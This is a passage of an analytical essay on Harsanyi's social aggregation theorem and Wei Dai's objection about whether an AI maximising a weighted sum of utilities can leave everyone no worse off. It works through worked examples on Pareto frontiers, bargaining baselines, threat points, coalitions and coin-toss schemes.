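A compromise that both agents prefer to war resolves the conflict only if it is also better for them than a fair coin toss between paperclips and staples. Suppose both agents would accept a universe of wire hooks, worth $c$ to each of them. If $c$ is 0.45, both prefer the hooks to war, but the coin toss gives each agent 0.5, so the hooks lie below the frontier and the AI won't choose them under any weights. If $c$ is 0.51, the hooks become a corner of the frontier, and the AI chooses them if the ratio of the two weights is between about 0.96 and 1.04. This range widens as $c$ rises, reaching 2/3 to 3/2 when $c$ is 0.6, which gives the designer a larger margin for error.

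### Curved frontiers and modest goals

Splitting a resource is often better for both parties than tossing a coin for all of it. Suppose party 1 gets a share $s$ and party 2 gets the rest, with utilities $\sqrt{s}$ and $\sqrt{1-s}$. Both have diminishing returns, meaning each extra bit of the resource adds less utility than the bit before. Having everything is still worth 1 and having nothing 0, so a war that each has a 30% chance of winning outright still gives a baseline of (0.3, 0.3). Half the resource is worth about 0.71 to each party, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth only 0.5.

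The squares of the two utilities add up to 1, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle. A weighted-sum AI maximises $a\sqrt{s} + b\sqrt{1-s}$. At the best division, moving a tiny amount from one party to the other makes no difference to the sum, which requires $a/\sqrt{s} = b/\sqrt{1-s}$. Solving for the utilities gives

$$u_1 = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

Equal weights give each party about 0.71. Weights of 51 and 49, which left the staple agent with nothing, now give about 0.72 and 0.69. Party 1 stays above 0.3 if $a/b$ is more than about 0.31, and party 2 does if $a/b$ is less than about 3.2. The designer can therefore get the ratio of the weights wrong by a factor of three without harming either party.

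Every point between the two ends of an arc like this is the single best point for some positive weights, so the designer can select any division on it that harms neither party, including Nash's. The ends themselves need a weight of zero, which is why the theorem guarantees only non-negative weights. Equal weights can still harm a party. If the parties already hold 9% and 81% of the resource, and waste the rest, the baseline is (0.3, 0.9). Equal weights would lower party 2's utility from 0.9 to 0.71. To harm neither party, the ratio $a/b$ has to be between about 0.31 and 0.48.

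All-or-nothing goals also cause no conflict if they require few enough resources. If the paperclip agent and the staple agent each need at most 50% of the universe, the AI can satisfy both. The point (1, 1) is then feasible and is the only point on the frontier, so any positive weights select it. If each agent needs even slightly more than half, (1, 1) is infeasible and the conflict returns. For three agents with equal thresholds, the limit is a third. If each needs 40%, the AI can satisfy any two of them. A weighted-sum AI leaves out the agent with the smallest weight, although a lottery could give each agent a two-thirds chance.

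### Are people's values like this?

A commenter under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* told Dai that people who had time to reflect and learn would not have such discrete values. Dai accepted this as a possible solution. A designer relying on this solution would have to show that, given people's real values, a VNM-rational AI wouldn't harm anyone who must not lose out.

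For much of what people want for themselves, this seems right. Someone who takes a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000 has diminishing returns to money over that range. People's private wants may also be met at a low threshold. An AI that controlled enormous resources might be able to feed, house and cure everyone with a small part of them.

But the conflict can remain even when values are not all-or-nothing. Suppose each party's utility equals its share, $s$ or $1-s$, so that every bit of the resource is worth as much as the last. The AI can split the resource however it likes, but the frontier is the same straight line as in Dai's example, and the party with the larger weight gets everything. The conflict also remains with increasing returns. If the utilities are $s^2$ and $(1-s)^2$, an even split gives each party 0.25, while a fair coin flip for the whole resource gives each an expected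 utility of 0.5, so the frontier again consists of lotteries over who gets everything.

So the reply needs diminishing returns, and fairly strong ones. With utilities $s^{0.9}$ and $(1-s)^{0.9}$, which are only slightly curved, the best division satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{10}.$$

A small difference in weights becomes a large difference in shares. To keep both parties' utilities above 0.3, $a/b$ has to lie between about 0.90 and 1.11, whereas with square-root utilities it can range from 0.31 to 3.2. A designer who is unsure of the parties' utility scales could easily miss the narrower range. The conflict weakens gradually as the frontier becomes more curved.

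Not every party needs diminishing returns for the conflict to disappear. If party 1's utility is $s$ and party 2's is $\sqrt{1-s}$, equal weights give them utilities of 0.75 and 0.5. But in a larger group, the conflict remains between any two parties whose utilities are linear in the resource, because the one with less weighted utility per unit gets none of what the AI could divide between them.

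A person's own comfort surely has diminishing returns, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value resources linearly, so that a second galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. Forethought's essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and value its uses linearly. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", the essay's name for something that everyone values. They each value self-simulations a thousand times as much as consensium, and other people's self-simulations hardly at all.

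Linear values cause no conflict here. Suppose a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each person and a galaxy of their own simulations is worth 1,000. When everyone acts alone, each person gets 1,000. If they all make consensium instead, each gets a million, because everyone benefits from every galaxy. An AI that weighs them equally makes only consensium, and this changes only if one person holds more than a thousandth of the total weight. The all-consensium future is a corner of the frontier, and it leaves everyone far above the baseline. The conflict depends on whether the parties want anything in common, as well as on how quickly their returns diminish.

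Parties may also care about different features of the same thing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists together control the future. If there were a way to manage the wild that preserved most of what the ecologists value and prevented most of the animals' suffering, each side might rate it at 0.7 of a complete victory. Both sides would then prefer it to a coin toss, so the conflict would disappear.

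Money can bring the conflict back. If the parties have a resource that both value linearly, and enough of it to pay for any change in the outcome, then the Pareto frontier becomes completely flat, as *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains. Economists welcome this case because it makes bargaining simple. Under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the parties maximise the total gain and split it equally. A weighted-sum AI that counts everyone's money equally will also maximise the total, but it is indifferent to how the total is split. With any other weights, it transfers as much money as it can to one party.

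The reply from considered values therefore works well for private consumption and for parties with important goals in common. It is weak when people want as much as possible of different things, and it doesn't help at all when they want a single thing they can't share, such as sole custody of a child.

### One set of weights for several choices

So far the AI has made a single choice. A real one would make many, and if it is VNM-rational it must use the same weights in all of them. This can cause harm even when each choice, taken alone, has a harmless corner. Keep the baseline at (0.3, 0.3) and suppose that the AI may face either of these choices:

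| | Extreme option | Compromise | Weights that select the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.45) | $a/b < 9/11$ |
| Second choice | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) | $a/b > 11/9$ |

In the first choice, the compromise scores $0.45a + 0.45b$ and the extreme option scores $a$, so the compromise wins when $0.45b > 0.55a$, or $a/b < 9/11$. In the second choice, with the parties' roles reversed, the compromise wins when $a/b > 11/9$. No weights meet both conditions, so every weighted-sum AI will reduce one party to zero in at least one of the choices, or at best be indifferent about doing so.

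If the two choices are equally likely and we judge the AI's plan for both as one policy, an AI that always compromises gives each party 0.45. An AI with equal weights gives everything to party 1 in the first choice and everything to party 2 in the second, so beforehand each party expects 0.5. Both parties prefer this, and both are well above the baseline. The parties' uncertainty about which choice will come up serves the same purpose as the fair coin in Dai's example. Unlike the coin, though, this policy doesn't depend on an exact tie, because any ratio of weights between 9/11 and 11/9 produces it.

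A reply under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* used a similar example against the rule of maximising the smallest utility. In that example, the compromise is worth 1 to each party, and each extreme option is worth 4 to one and 0 to the other. The rule compromises in both choices and gives each party 1, while maximising the plain sum gives each an expected 2. The commenter hoped to replace the assumption that the AI is VNM-rational with a stronger Pareto principle that would apply to whole policies, whatever the probabilities of the choices. Myerson (1981) had proved a similar theorem in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, which shows that a Pareto-optimal rule satisfying a linearity condition must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Peitler describes a later version of the condition,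 in which an arbitrator doesn't yet know the options and plans a choice for each possible set of them. The plan's expected result must be what the arbitrator would choose from the expected set of options. Always compromising fails this condition because it yields (0.45, 0.45) when (0.5, 0.5) was available.

Peitler counts a bargaining rule as rational if its selections in each problem fit some VNM preference, even if that preference differs between problems. Under a similar standard, an AI could use weights of 1 and 2 in the first choice and 2 and 1 in the second, and harm nobody in either. But taken together, its choices violate independence. It prefers the compromise to each extreme option, and by the Pareto principle it prefers a fair lottery between those options to the compromise. The AI without a coin had the same pattern of preferences, with the war in place of the compromise.

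Nisan and Dai disagreed about how much this matters. Nisan argued that a chooser who can assign probabilities to all future situations and commit to a plan has only one choice to make, which policy to follow, and so should fix the weights now and keep them. Dai replied that different probabilities call for different weights, so no single weighted sum can reproduce a fair procedure in every situation. In a note added to the post, Nisan conceded that the weights depend on the chooser's beliefs and that it is unclear whether to use past or present beliefs.

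With equal weights and even odds between the two choices, each party expects 0.5. If the AI and both parties then learn that the first choice has a 90% chance of coming up, the same weights give party 1 an expected 0.9 and party 2 only 0.1. Weights that favour party 2 enough would give party 1 about 0.41 and party 2 about 0.51, which would meet the no-harm constraint on the new odds. But an AI that switched to those weights would no longer be maximising the sum it started with. If it keeps the equal weights and the first choice comes up, party 2 expects nothing from it, even though party 2 had good reason to accept the AI beforehand.

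## Should the AI have to leave everyone at least as well off, and compared with what?

Dai's conflict arises only when an AI must meet all three demands, so a designer can avoid it by dropping one of them. The no-harm constraint looks like the easiest to give up. Several people who replied to Dai under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* didn't think an AI should have to meet it.

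One reply described a kidnapper who gets much of his utility from keeping another person enslaved. Freeing the captive would make the kidnapper worse off, while continued captivity would leave the captive no worse off than before. So an AI that may never make anyone worse off seems to have to leave the captive enslaved, unless it controls something else the kidnapper wants and can compensate him for freeing the captive, which amounts to paying a ransom.

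Another participant was willing to let the AI leave some agents worse off, "if that's the kind of agents they are". These were agents who want hugely destructive fights and agents whose all-or-nothing goals keep them from compromising. Having all-or-nothing goals is probably not a fault. A patient who needs a whole liver has such a goal, and we don't usually think the patient deserves less protection because of it. And the paperclip agent and the staple agent are willing to compromise, since both would prefer a fair coin flip to the war.

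### Altruism or bargaining

The kidnapper is a harder case. Dai didn't defend him, but asked what an AI built on everyone's preferences is for. If its purpose is altruism, a designer could use his own considered values, which already include whatever concern he has for other people. Dai thought the more relevant purposes were cooperation, bargaining and politics. On that view, the guarantee doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. People who expect the AI to make them worse off have a reason to shut the project down, and the guarantee is meant to remove that reason. Dai granted that the designer could limit the guarantee to people with the power to stop the project, but the designer doesn't get to decide who those people are.

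Power comes in degrees, and so does the protection it buys. Suppose a party expects utility $u$ from the AI and $d$ without it. It can try to stop the project at a cost of $c$, measured in its own utility, and it succeeds with probability $q$. If it fails, it still gets $u$. Trying is worthwhile when $q(d-u) > c$, so the designer can prevent it by ensuring that

$$u \ge d - \frac{c}{q}.$$

A party that is certain to succeed in stopping the project, and loses nothing by doing so, must get its full baseline. If another party has a baseline of 0.3 but only a 10% chance of stopping the project, and loses 0.02 by trying, the designer can leave it with as little as 0.1 without giving it a reason to try. A party with no chance of stopping the project is guaranteed nothing.

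This protects governments that could shut the project down, rivals who could sabotage it, and engineers who could refuse to finish it. It leaves out young children, animals, people not yet born, and anyone who never hears of the project. The kidnapper, unlike the captive, may well be able to obstruct an AI. Dai offered this as a fact about what an AI project needs to survive, though it would be indefensible as a moral principle.

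A designer may still have practical reasons to include people who have no power. Elsewhere in the same discussion, a participant considered an AI that counted only the preferences of those who had worked on it or supported it, and suspected that this would be a terrible way to motivate people to help. The designer may also care about the others, but Dai pointed out that this doesn't remove the conflict. Someone whose altruism consists in not wanting to make anyone in a certain group worse off may have preferences that are not VNM-rational, for the same reason that the AI's would not be. Those preferences would themselves violate one of AlexMennen's assumptions.

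### Three baselines for one captive

So far the baseline has been what each party would get if nobody built the AI. In the kidnapper objection, the baseline is instead the kidnapper's life now. A third possible baseline is what each party has a right to.

Suppose that keeping the captive is worth 1 to the kidnapper and losing him is worth 0, while going free is worth 1 to the captive and remaining captive is worth 0. Without the AI, the police have a 60% chance of freeing the captive. The AI has nothing else to offer the kidnapper or the captive.

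| Baseline | Kidnapper | Captive | What the no-harm constraint requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present state | 1 | 0 | Leave the captive where he is |
| The world without the AI | 0.4 | 0.6 | Free the captive with a probability of exactly 60% |
| Moral entitlement | 0 | 1 | Free the captive |

The objection is very strong against the first baseline but doesn't count against the third. It is weaker against the second than it looks, but an AI that gives the kidnapper a 40% chance of keeping a slave is still hard to accept.

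The baseline also determines whether the constraint conflicts with the VNM axioms. A weighted-sum AI can satisfy the first baseline by giving the kidnapper the larger weight, and the third by giving it to the captive. The second requires a lottery, which the AI can pick only if the weights are equal. Using a moral baseline instead of the world without the AI therefore removes the conflict in this case, but the designer then needs a theory of what people are entitled to, and the parties may not agree on one. Entitlements can also be incompatible. If the paperclip agent and the staple agent each have a right to a 60% chance of success, no AI can honour both rights, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. An AI can always meet the baseline of the world without it, provided that it is able to stand aside.

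### The same goods, different owners

The participant who was willing to let some agents lose expected that, with real people, the AI would leave nobody worse off. But the participant didn't want to build that guarantee into the AI, because its behaviour would then depend too much on the status quo.

The dependence is easy to see in an example from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), in which two people, Bill and Jack, can swap goods but have no money. Before trading, Bill's goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill ends up with goods worth 24 to him, and Jack with goods worth 11 to Jack.

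A weighted-sum AI would divide the goods as Nash's deal does if Jack's weight were between two and three times Bill's. It gives each item to the person for whom its weighted value is higher, whoever owned it at the start. Suppose that the pen, which is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, was Bill's until Jack stole it. If we count the pen as Bill's, the baseline changes from 12 for Bill and 6 for Jack to 22 and 5. Nash's deal leaves both men above either baseline. But if Jack's weight is 3.5 times Bill's, the AI gives Jack the knife as well, and the totals are 18 for Bill and 13 for Jack. Both men then have more than they hold now, but Bill has 4 less than he would hold if Jack had not stolen the pen. An AI with a built-in guarantee that nobody ends up worse off may therefore divide the goods this way if the pen counts as Jack's, but not if it counts as Bill's, although the goods and both men's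 tastes are the same.

Whether this is a defect depends on the reason for the guarantee. An impartial altruist has no obvious reason to care who held the pen first, unless theft or desert is involved. A bargainer has to care, because Bill and Jack can each walk away with what they have. Bargaining requires that the parties expect no loss while they can still stop the project, but it gives the AI no reason to honour the guarantee once they can't. That is an argument for building the guarantee into the AI, since otherwise the parties would have to trust it to honour the guarantee after the bargaining reason had gone.

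### Making the fallback worse

Nash's 1950 theory covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. Bill and Jack fit this description because each keeps his own goods if they don't trade, but two agents who will fight for the universe don't fit it. In bargaining theory, the fallback is often called the threat point, and Esteban and Sakovics describe it as the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction after talks fail. If the parties can influence that interaction, they can influence the baseline used to judge whether anyone is worse off.

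Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases of this kind. Each party first commits itself to what it will do if there is no agreement, and the result of those commitments becomes the point from which they bargain. In Dai's example the two agents' chances of success add up to 1 in any efficient agreement, and Nash's rule gives each its fallback plus half of what is left over. If the fallbacks are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the paperclip agent gets

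$$u_1 = d_1 + \frac{1 - d_1 - d_2}{2} = \frac{1 + d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

Each agent's share depends only on the difference between the fallbacks. With fallbacks of 0.3 each, both agents get 0.5. Suppose the paperclip agent now builds a weapon so destructive that a war would leave that agent with a 20% chance of success and the staple agent with none. This lowers the paperclip agent's fallback by 0.1 and the staple agent's by 0.3, so the paperclip agent's share of the agreement rises to 0.6. In this setting, a threat benefits the side making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

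The weapon's effect on the no-harm constraint is worse. The baseline is now (0.2, 0), so making paperclips with certainty leaves neither agent worse off. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum and gives the paperclip agent the larger weight can satisfy all three demands without tossing a coin. The conflict disappears because the weapon has cut the staple agent's baseline to 0, where the guarantee gives that agent no protection.

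Threats aren't always believable, however. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, analysed a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can then punish or accept. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat somewhat implausible, so the threatener's main problem is making it believable enough. The paperclip agent has this problem because, if the staple agent refused to give in, the paperclip agent would do better fighting an ordinary war, with a 30% chance of winning, than using the weapon. An AI that forecasts what would happen without it should therefore ignore the weapon, unless the paperclip agent has bound itself to use it. Machines might make such commitments easier. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers AI systems programmed to retaliate even when doing so no longer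 makes sense, though as a way for rival powers to enforce an agreement.

A designer could also set the baseline as of a date before anyone expected the AI, so that nobody could gain by arming later. A participant in the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggested a similar remedy for a related problem. If the AI is to serve everybody alive when it takes over, people have a reason to raise children who share their values and to kill people who don't. The participant suggested counting the people alive on a past date instead. An early baseline date works well for an altruistic designer but less well for one who is bargaining, because an agent with a weapon and a binding commitment to use it can stop the project whatever date the designer has chosen.

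With three or more parties, groups can make threats that no single member could. Suppose three agents have all-or-nothing goals, and only one can succeed. Each has a 20% chance alone, but any two could join forces, win with probability 0.8, and divide that chance between them by lottery. An AI that gives each agent a one-third chance leaves nobody below 0.2, but any two would do better without it because their combined chance under the AI is only two-thirds. No lottery can give every pair a combined chance of at least 0.8, because the three agents' chances would have to add up to at least 1.2, and they can't total more than 1. So a guarantee to each party separately may not be enough to keep a project safe from obstruction, and a guarantee to every possible coalition may be impossible.

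In their version of Nash's theory, Ray and Vohra (2024) subtract each individual's fallback from that individual's payoff, as Nash did, so someone with a better fallback gets a better deal even when the deal is already well above that fallback. But they use a coalition's threat only to rule out agreements that give the coalition too little. The no-harm constraint likewise uses each individual's baseline only to rule out outcomes that leave that individual below it.

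### Losers nobody can predict

The constraint concerns expected utility, which changes as people learn more. One participant argued that even on the bargaining view, an AI may leave some people worse off, as long as those people can't tell in advance that they will lose. Everyone can then gain in expectation from an AI that is willing to sacrifice a few people for large benefits to the rest.

Dai agreed, and said this was why he had written "worse off in expected utility". But he thought the losers would have to be unpredictable even to someone who knew every detail of how the AI worked. Otherwise each party would do best to study the design and try to shut the project down if it found that it would lose.

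The paperclip and staple agents show how much damage this can do. Suppose the AI's weights are either 51 and 49 or the reverse. Both agents think these equally likely, and either of them can read the design before launch and stop the project at no cost, which leads to the war. An agent that learns it has the smaller weight will do so, because the war gives it 0.3 and the AI gives it 0. Their expected utilities, with the paperclip agent's first, are these:

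| | Staple agent doesn't read | Staple agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent doesn't read | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.65 |
| Paperclip agent reads | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.3 |

An agent that reads alone gets everything half the time and falls back on the war the other half, which averages 0.65. Reading is better for each agent whatever the other does. But if both read, one of them always finds that it will lose, so the project never goes ahead and both end up with 0.3, the same as if nobody had proposed an AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both do worse than they could have.

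A coin that the AI tosses only after the parties can no longer stop it would pass Dai's test, because reading can't reveal how it will land. Dai thought the easiest solution was to design the AI explicitly not to make certain people worse off, rather than rely on this happening as a side effect of other choices.

### Agreements that depend on not knowing

Some agreements can benefit every party only if they are made before anyone knows who will come out ahead. Forethought examines such agreements in the context of a possible "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up technical and intellectual progress. In its main example, the United States and China both expect that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to seize nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the base-10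 logarithm of the units it controls, so winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0.

If the odds are even, each side has an expected utility of 2, which is also the utility of 100 units for certain. An agreement therefore leaves neither side worse off if it guarantees each at least 100 units, and the other 9,800 are theirs to divide. If the United States has a probability $p$ of winning, the two minimum amounts are $10^{4p}$ and $10^{4(1-p)}$, and the room for agreement shrinks as the odds become more lopsided:

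| Chance that the US wins | Minimum for the US | Minimum for China | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. Waiting reduces the surplus on average, even if one side is already ahead. A rational forecaster can't expect its estimate of $p$ to rise or fall on average, and news that moves the estimate away from 50% reduces the surplus by more than equally likely news in the other direction increases it. Starting from even odds, for instance, news that moves the estimate to either 90% or 10% reduces the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016.

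With the same figures, whether an AI meets the no-harm constraint depends on the date of the assessment. Because both sides have steeply diminishing returns, a weighted-sum AI would divide the resources in proportion to the two weights. At even odds, any division from 1% to 99% harms neither side, so almost any weights meet the constraint. By the time the American chance reaches 99%, the American weight has to be more than ten times the Chinese one, so an AI with equal weights, which met the constraint at even odds, now badly violates it.

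An early agreement also has to hold once one side is confident of winning and so has a strong reason to break it. Forethought discusses several ways to enforce the agreement. One is a jointly built force run by AI systems that are bound to enforce the terms, which resembles the merged AI that Dai imagined in 2008. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mechanism would work, but is fairly unsure.

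Forethought worries most that people will make such deals before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. Forethought distinguishes this kind of mistake from ordinary regret. Someone who loses a fair bet may wish they had not made it, but their reasoning was sound at the time. Someone who misunderstood what they were giving up has a better complaint. Forethought suggests limiting what people can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and allowing agreements to be cancelled if they were clearly unwise when the parties made them. The rules for cancelling would have to be strict, because every loser will be tempted to claim a mistake. If losers could get out easily, the agreement would fail in the same way as the AI whose design anyone can read.

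### Does agreement in ignorance count?

All of this assumes that a gain in everyone's expected utility is a good reason to act. Philosophers and economists call this principle ex ante Pareto, the form of the Pareto principle that Pivato and Tchouante name in their statement of Harsanyi's theorem. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* starts from the premise that an ethics centred on other people should prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for no one. If everyone judges that a gamble improves their own prospects, it is hard to say on whose behalf the AI would refuse it.

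Critics reply that the AI would be refusing the toss on behalf of the agent who is going to lose. Both agents prefer a fair coin toss to the wire hooks, which are worth 0.45 to each of them. But everyone knows that the toss will leave one agent with nothing, and that this agent would want the hooks if it knew the result. The agents agree to the toss only because they don't know which of them will lose, and it isn't obvious why an AI should give weight to an agreement that would end as soon as they found out.

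This objection does not by itself support the hooks. If both agents knew how the coin would land, one would want the hooks and the other would want the toss, so they would disagree, and that doesn't favour either option. To conclude that the hooks are better, a critic has to add that an equal outcome is better in itself, or that the loser's complaint counts for more than the winner's gain. Those are serious moral views, but they are independent of the point about ignorance. That point is stronger when the parties agree only because they hold different beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts that the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity", but here both agents correctly believe that the coin is fair.

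Someone who judges by outcomes may want the no-harm constraint to apply ex post as well, so that nobody ends up with less than they would actually have had. The fair coin fails this stricter test, since it may produce staples when the paperclip agent would have won the war. An AI that could foresee the war's result could pass by making paperclips in the 30% of cases where the paperclip agent would have won, making staples in the 30% where the staple agent would have won, and tossing a coin in the remaining 40%. Each agent would still expect 0.5 beforehand. But in most cases the AI's choice would depend on who would have won a war that never took place, which makes it about as dependent on the status quo as an AI could be.

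## Can a coin toss make a rational AI fair?

Both of Dai's agents would accept a fair coin toss, but no VNM-rational AI can prefer the toss to both of its results. Perhaps the AI doesn't have to. The parties could toss the coin themselves and then build an AI to suit the result, or they could make the AI's goals depend on the toss. They could also give the AI an ordinary weighted sum to maximise and forbid it from leaving anyone below the baseline.

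### Tossing the coin before building the AI

A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* recalled proposing, in a January 2011 e-mail to a decision theory mailing list, that the parties first agree on a point on the Pareto frontier, given what they know at the time. They would then follow a procedure, with coin tosses if necessary, that gives each of them the agreed expected utility and always ends in a VNM-rational AI.

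For the paperclip agent and the staple agent, the agreed point might be (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). They toss a fair coin and build an AI that maximises only paperclips if it lands heads, or only staples if it lands tails. Each agent expects 0.5, above its baseline of 0.3, and neither possible AI violates an axiom. Years later, a reader of Dai's 2008 post suggested much the same idea, in which the two AIs would hand over their power, toss a coin they both trusted, and build a new AI to maximise one of their utility functions.

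The method works for any flat face of a frontier with finitely many corners, because every point on the face is a mixture of its corners. For example, the three agents who each need 40% of the universe can draw lots to decide who gets the smallest weight. Where the frontier is curved, the parties usually don't need a coin, because some set of weights is enough to select the agreed point.

Tossing a coin before building the AI also works without an exact tie. If paperclips succeed with probability 0.99 and staples with probability 0.98, an AI that weights both agents equally will make only paperclips, leaving the staple agent with nothing. Tossing first gives the paperclip agent a 0.495 chance of success and the staple agent a 0.49 chance. A new estimate of either probability won't change what the AI makes, because it gives no weight to the agent that lost the toss.

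The parties do have to find the frontier correctly, or they may settle for less than they could get. Suppose one of the two goals will turn out to be easy, with a 100% chance of success, and the other hard, with a 60% chance, and both agents think each goal is equally likely to be the easy one. If they toss a coin and build an AI for the winner, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, so each agent has a 40% chance of getting its goal. If they instead build an AI that weights the goals equally, it will find out which goal is easy and pursue that one, so each agent has a 50% chance. Their uncertainty about which goal is easy already gives them equal chances, and a coin toss only makes the AI spend resources on the hard goal half the time. The 2011 procedure allows for this if the parties compare complete policies before they agree on a point, but tossing a coin to decide whose utility function to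 install does not.

### Does the AI embody what the parties want?

Dai accepted that the 2011 procedure technically works, but he found it unsatisfying because the parties choose the fair point themselves, then use a coin and a VNM-rational AI merely to reach it. The AI doesn't embody their joint preferences. Dai argued that if people's preferences can be carried out only by choosing an AI with a coin, those preferences are not VNM-rational. He thought the coin distracted from the problem of getting an AI to embody such preferences correctly.

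The commenter replied by asking what it meant for the agents to "jointly" have preferences of this kind, and whether joint preferences had a definition. The answer changes which axiom the parties violate.

Suppose the two agents jointly prefer one lottery to another if and only if both prefer it. They jointly prefer the fair coin to war. They have no joint preference between the coin and certain paperclips, because the paperclip agent prefers the paperclips and the other agent prefers the coin. These joint preferences satisfy independence, since each agent's own preferences do, but they violate completeness. The agents never jointly prefer the coin to both of its results. They agree to the coin because neither can get a better deal from the other.

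Alternatively, their joint preferences might be whatever a bargaining rule would select for them. If the rule selects the coin over certain paperclips and over certain staples, it violates independence, as Dai said. But the two agents can accept the result of a bargain without jointly ranking it first. A buyer and a seller who settle on a price of $50 don't jointly prefer $50 to every other price. Dai's conclusion holds under both definitions, since each makes the joint preferences violate some axiom. His complaint about the AI depends on the bargaining definition, because unanimous preferences alone don't give the AI any reason to toss a coin.

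Keeping the fairness with the parties probably matters very little if they can foresee every decision the AI will face, because they can then compare all its possible policies beforehand. Real parties can't foresee every decision. An AI built after heads gives no weight to staples, so if it later finds a way to help the staple agent enormously by giving up a few paperclips, it won't take it. The parties can guard against this by giving the loser of the toss a small positive weight, but they have to guess how small it should be before they know what the AI will find.

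An AI that tried to be fair in each decision separately could do far worse. If the universe were divided into 100 equal regions and the AI tossed a fair coin for each, an agent that needed 60 regions would have less than a 3% chance of getting them, whereas one toss for the whole universe would give it a 50% chance. So an AI that embodied the parties' idea of fairness would have to apply it to whole plans, which the parties do themselves when they toss the coin first.

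### Making the AI's goals depend on the coin

The 2011 e-mail came up because someone had asked Dai about a different solution, which the questioner attributed to Yudkowsky. The AI's utility function would itself depend on the result of a coin toss. In the paperclip case, the AI could have these utilities:

| | Universe of paperclips | Universe of staples |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | 1 | 0 |
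| Coin lands tails | 0 | 1 |

Under the matched plan, the AI makes paperclips on heads and staples on tails. This plan has an expected utility of 1 for the AI, compared with 0.5 for always making paperclips or always making staples. The AI therefore strictly prefers the matched plan, and each agent gets an even chance.

The AI's preference for the matched plan is consistent with the proof that no VNM-rational agent prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes, because the outcomes now include the coin. The plan leads either to heads with paperclips or to tails with staples, and each of these is worth 1 to the AI, the same as the plan. The preference is also robust to small differences in the chance of success. With probabilities of 0.99 for paperclips and 0.98 for staples, the matched plan scores 0.985 and constant paperclips only 0.495.

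Dai wondered whether this was "too much of a hack". He asked for a general procedure for combining preferences that would give the same result here and sensible results elsewhere. A more definite problem is that the AI cares about something that matters to neither party. The paperclip agent wants paperclips and doesn't mind whether they follow heads or tails.

Consider the mismatched plan, staples on heads and paperclips on tails. It gives each agent 0.5, just as the matched plan does. Now suppose the matched plan carries a 1% risk that the AI fails and makes neither item, while the mismatched plan carries no risk. The expected utilities are:

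| | Paperclip agent | Staple agent | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched plan with a 1% risk of failure | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Mismatched plan with no risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both agents prefer the mismatched plan, but the AI prefers the other one, so the AI violates the Pareto principle. AlexMennen's proof implies such a violation for an AI that has a strict preference where everyone else is indifferent.

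The AI will probably never need the mismatched plan as described. If it can make staples on heads, it can presumably make paperclips on heads too, since a coin doesn't usually affect how hard a job is. But the same preference can cause trouble in more ordinary circumstances.

Suppose the AI misreads the coin 2% of the time and notices only after it has converted much of the universe into the wrong item. It can finish the job and be certain to succeed, or switch to the right item with a 50% chance of success. If it always finishes, each agent has a 50% chance overall of getting their item, because mistakes are equally likely in both directions. If it always switches, there is a 1% chance that neither agent gets their item, and each agent's chance falls to 49.5%. Before the toss, both agents would want the AI to finish, but it switches because it assigns no value to the wrong item.

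The loss is larger in the case of the easy and hard goals. The AI follows the coin even when it has discovered that the goal that lost the toss is the easy one, so each agent expects 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it could have had, a loss of one fifth.

A designer could make the coin matter less by having the AI value paperclips at 1.02 and staples at 1 on heads, and the reverse on tails. This AI pursues the easier goal when one is much easier, and uses the coin when the two are about equally hard. It still goes against the agents' shared preference for the mismatched plan if the risk in the matched plan is below about 2%, but it sides with them if the risk is higher. However, the coin now protects the agents only against small differences in how hard their goals are. If everyone knows that paperclips succeed with probability 0.99 and staples with probability 0.95, the AI makes paperclips even on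 tails, where they score 0.99 and staples score 0.969, so the staple agent gets nothing. A bigger bonus for following the coin would protect that agent, but it would also make the AI waste more when both agents would rather it ignored the coin.

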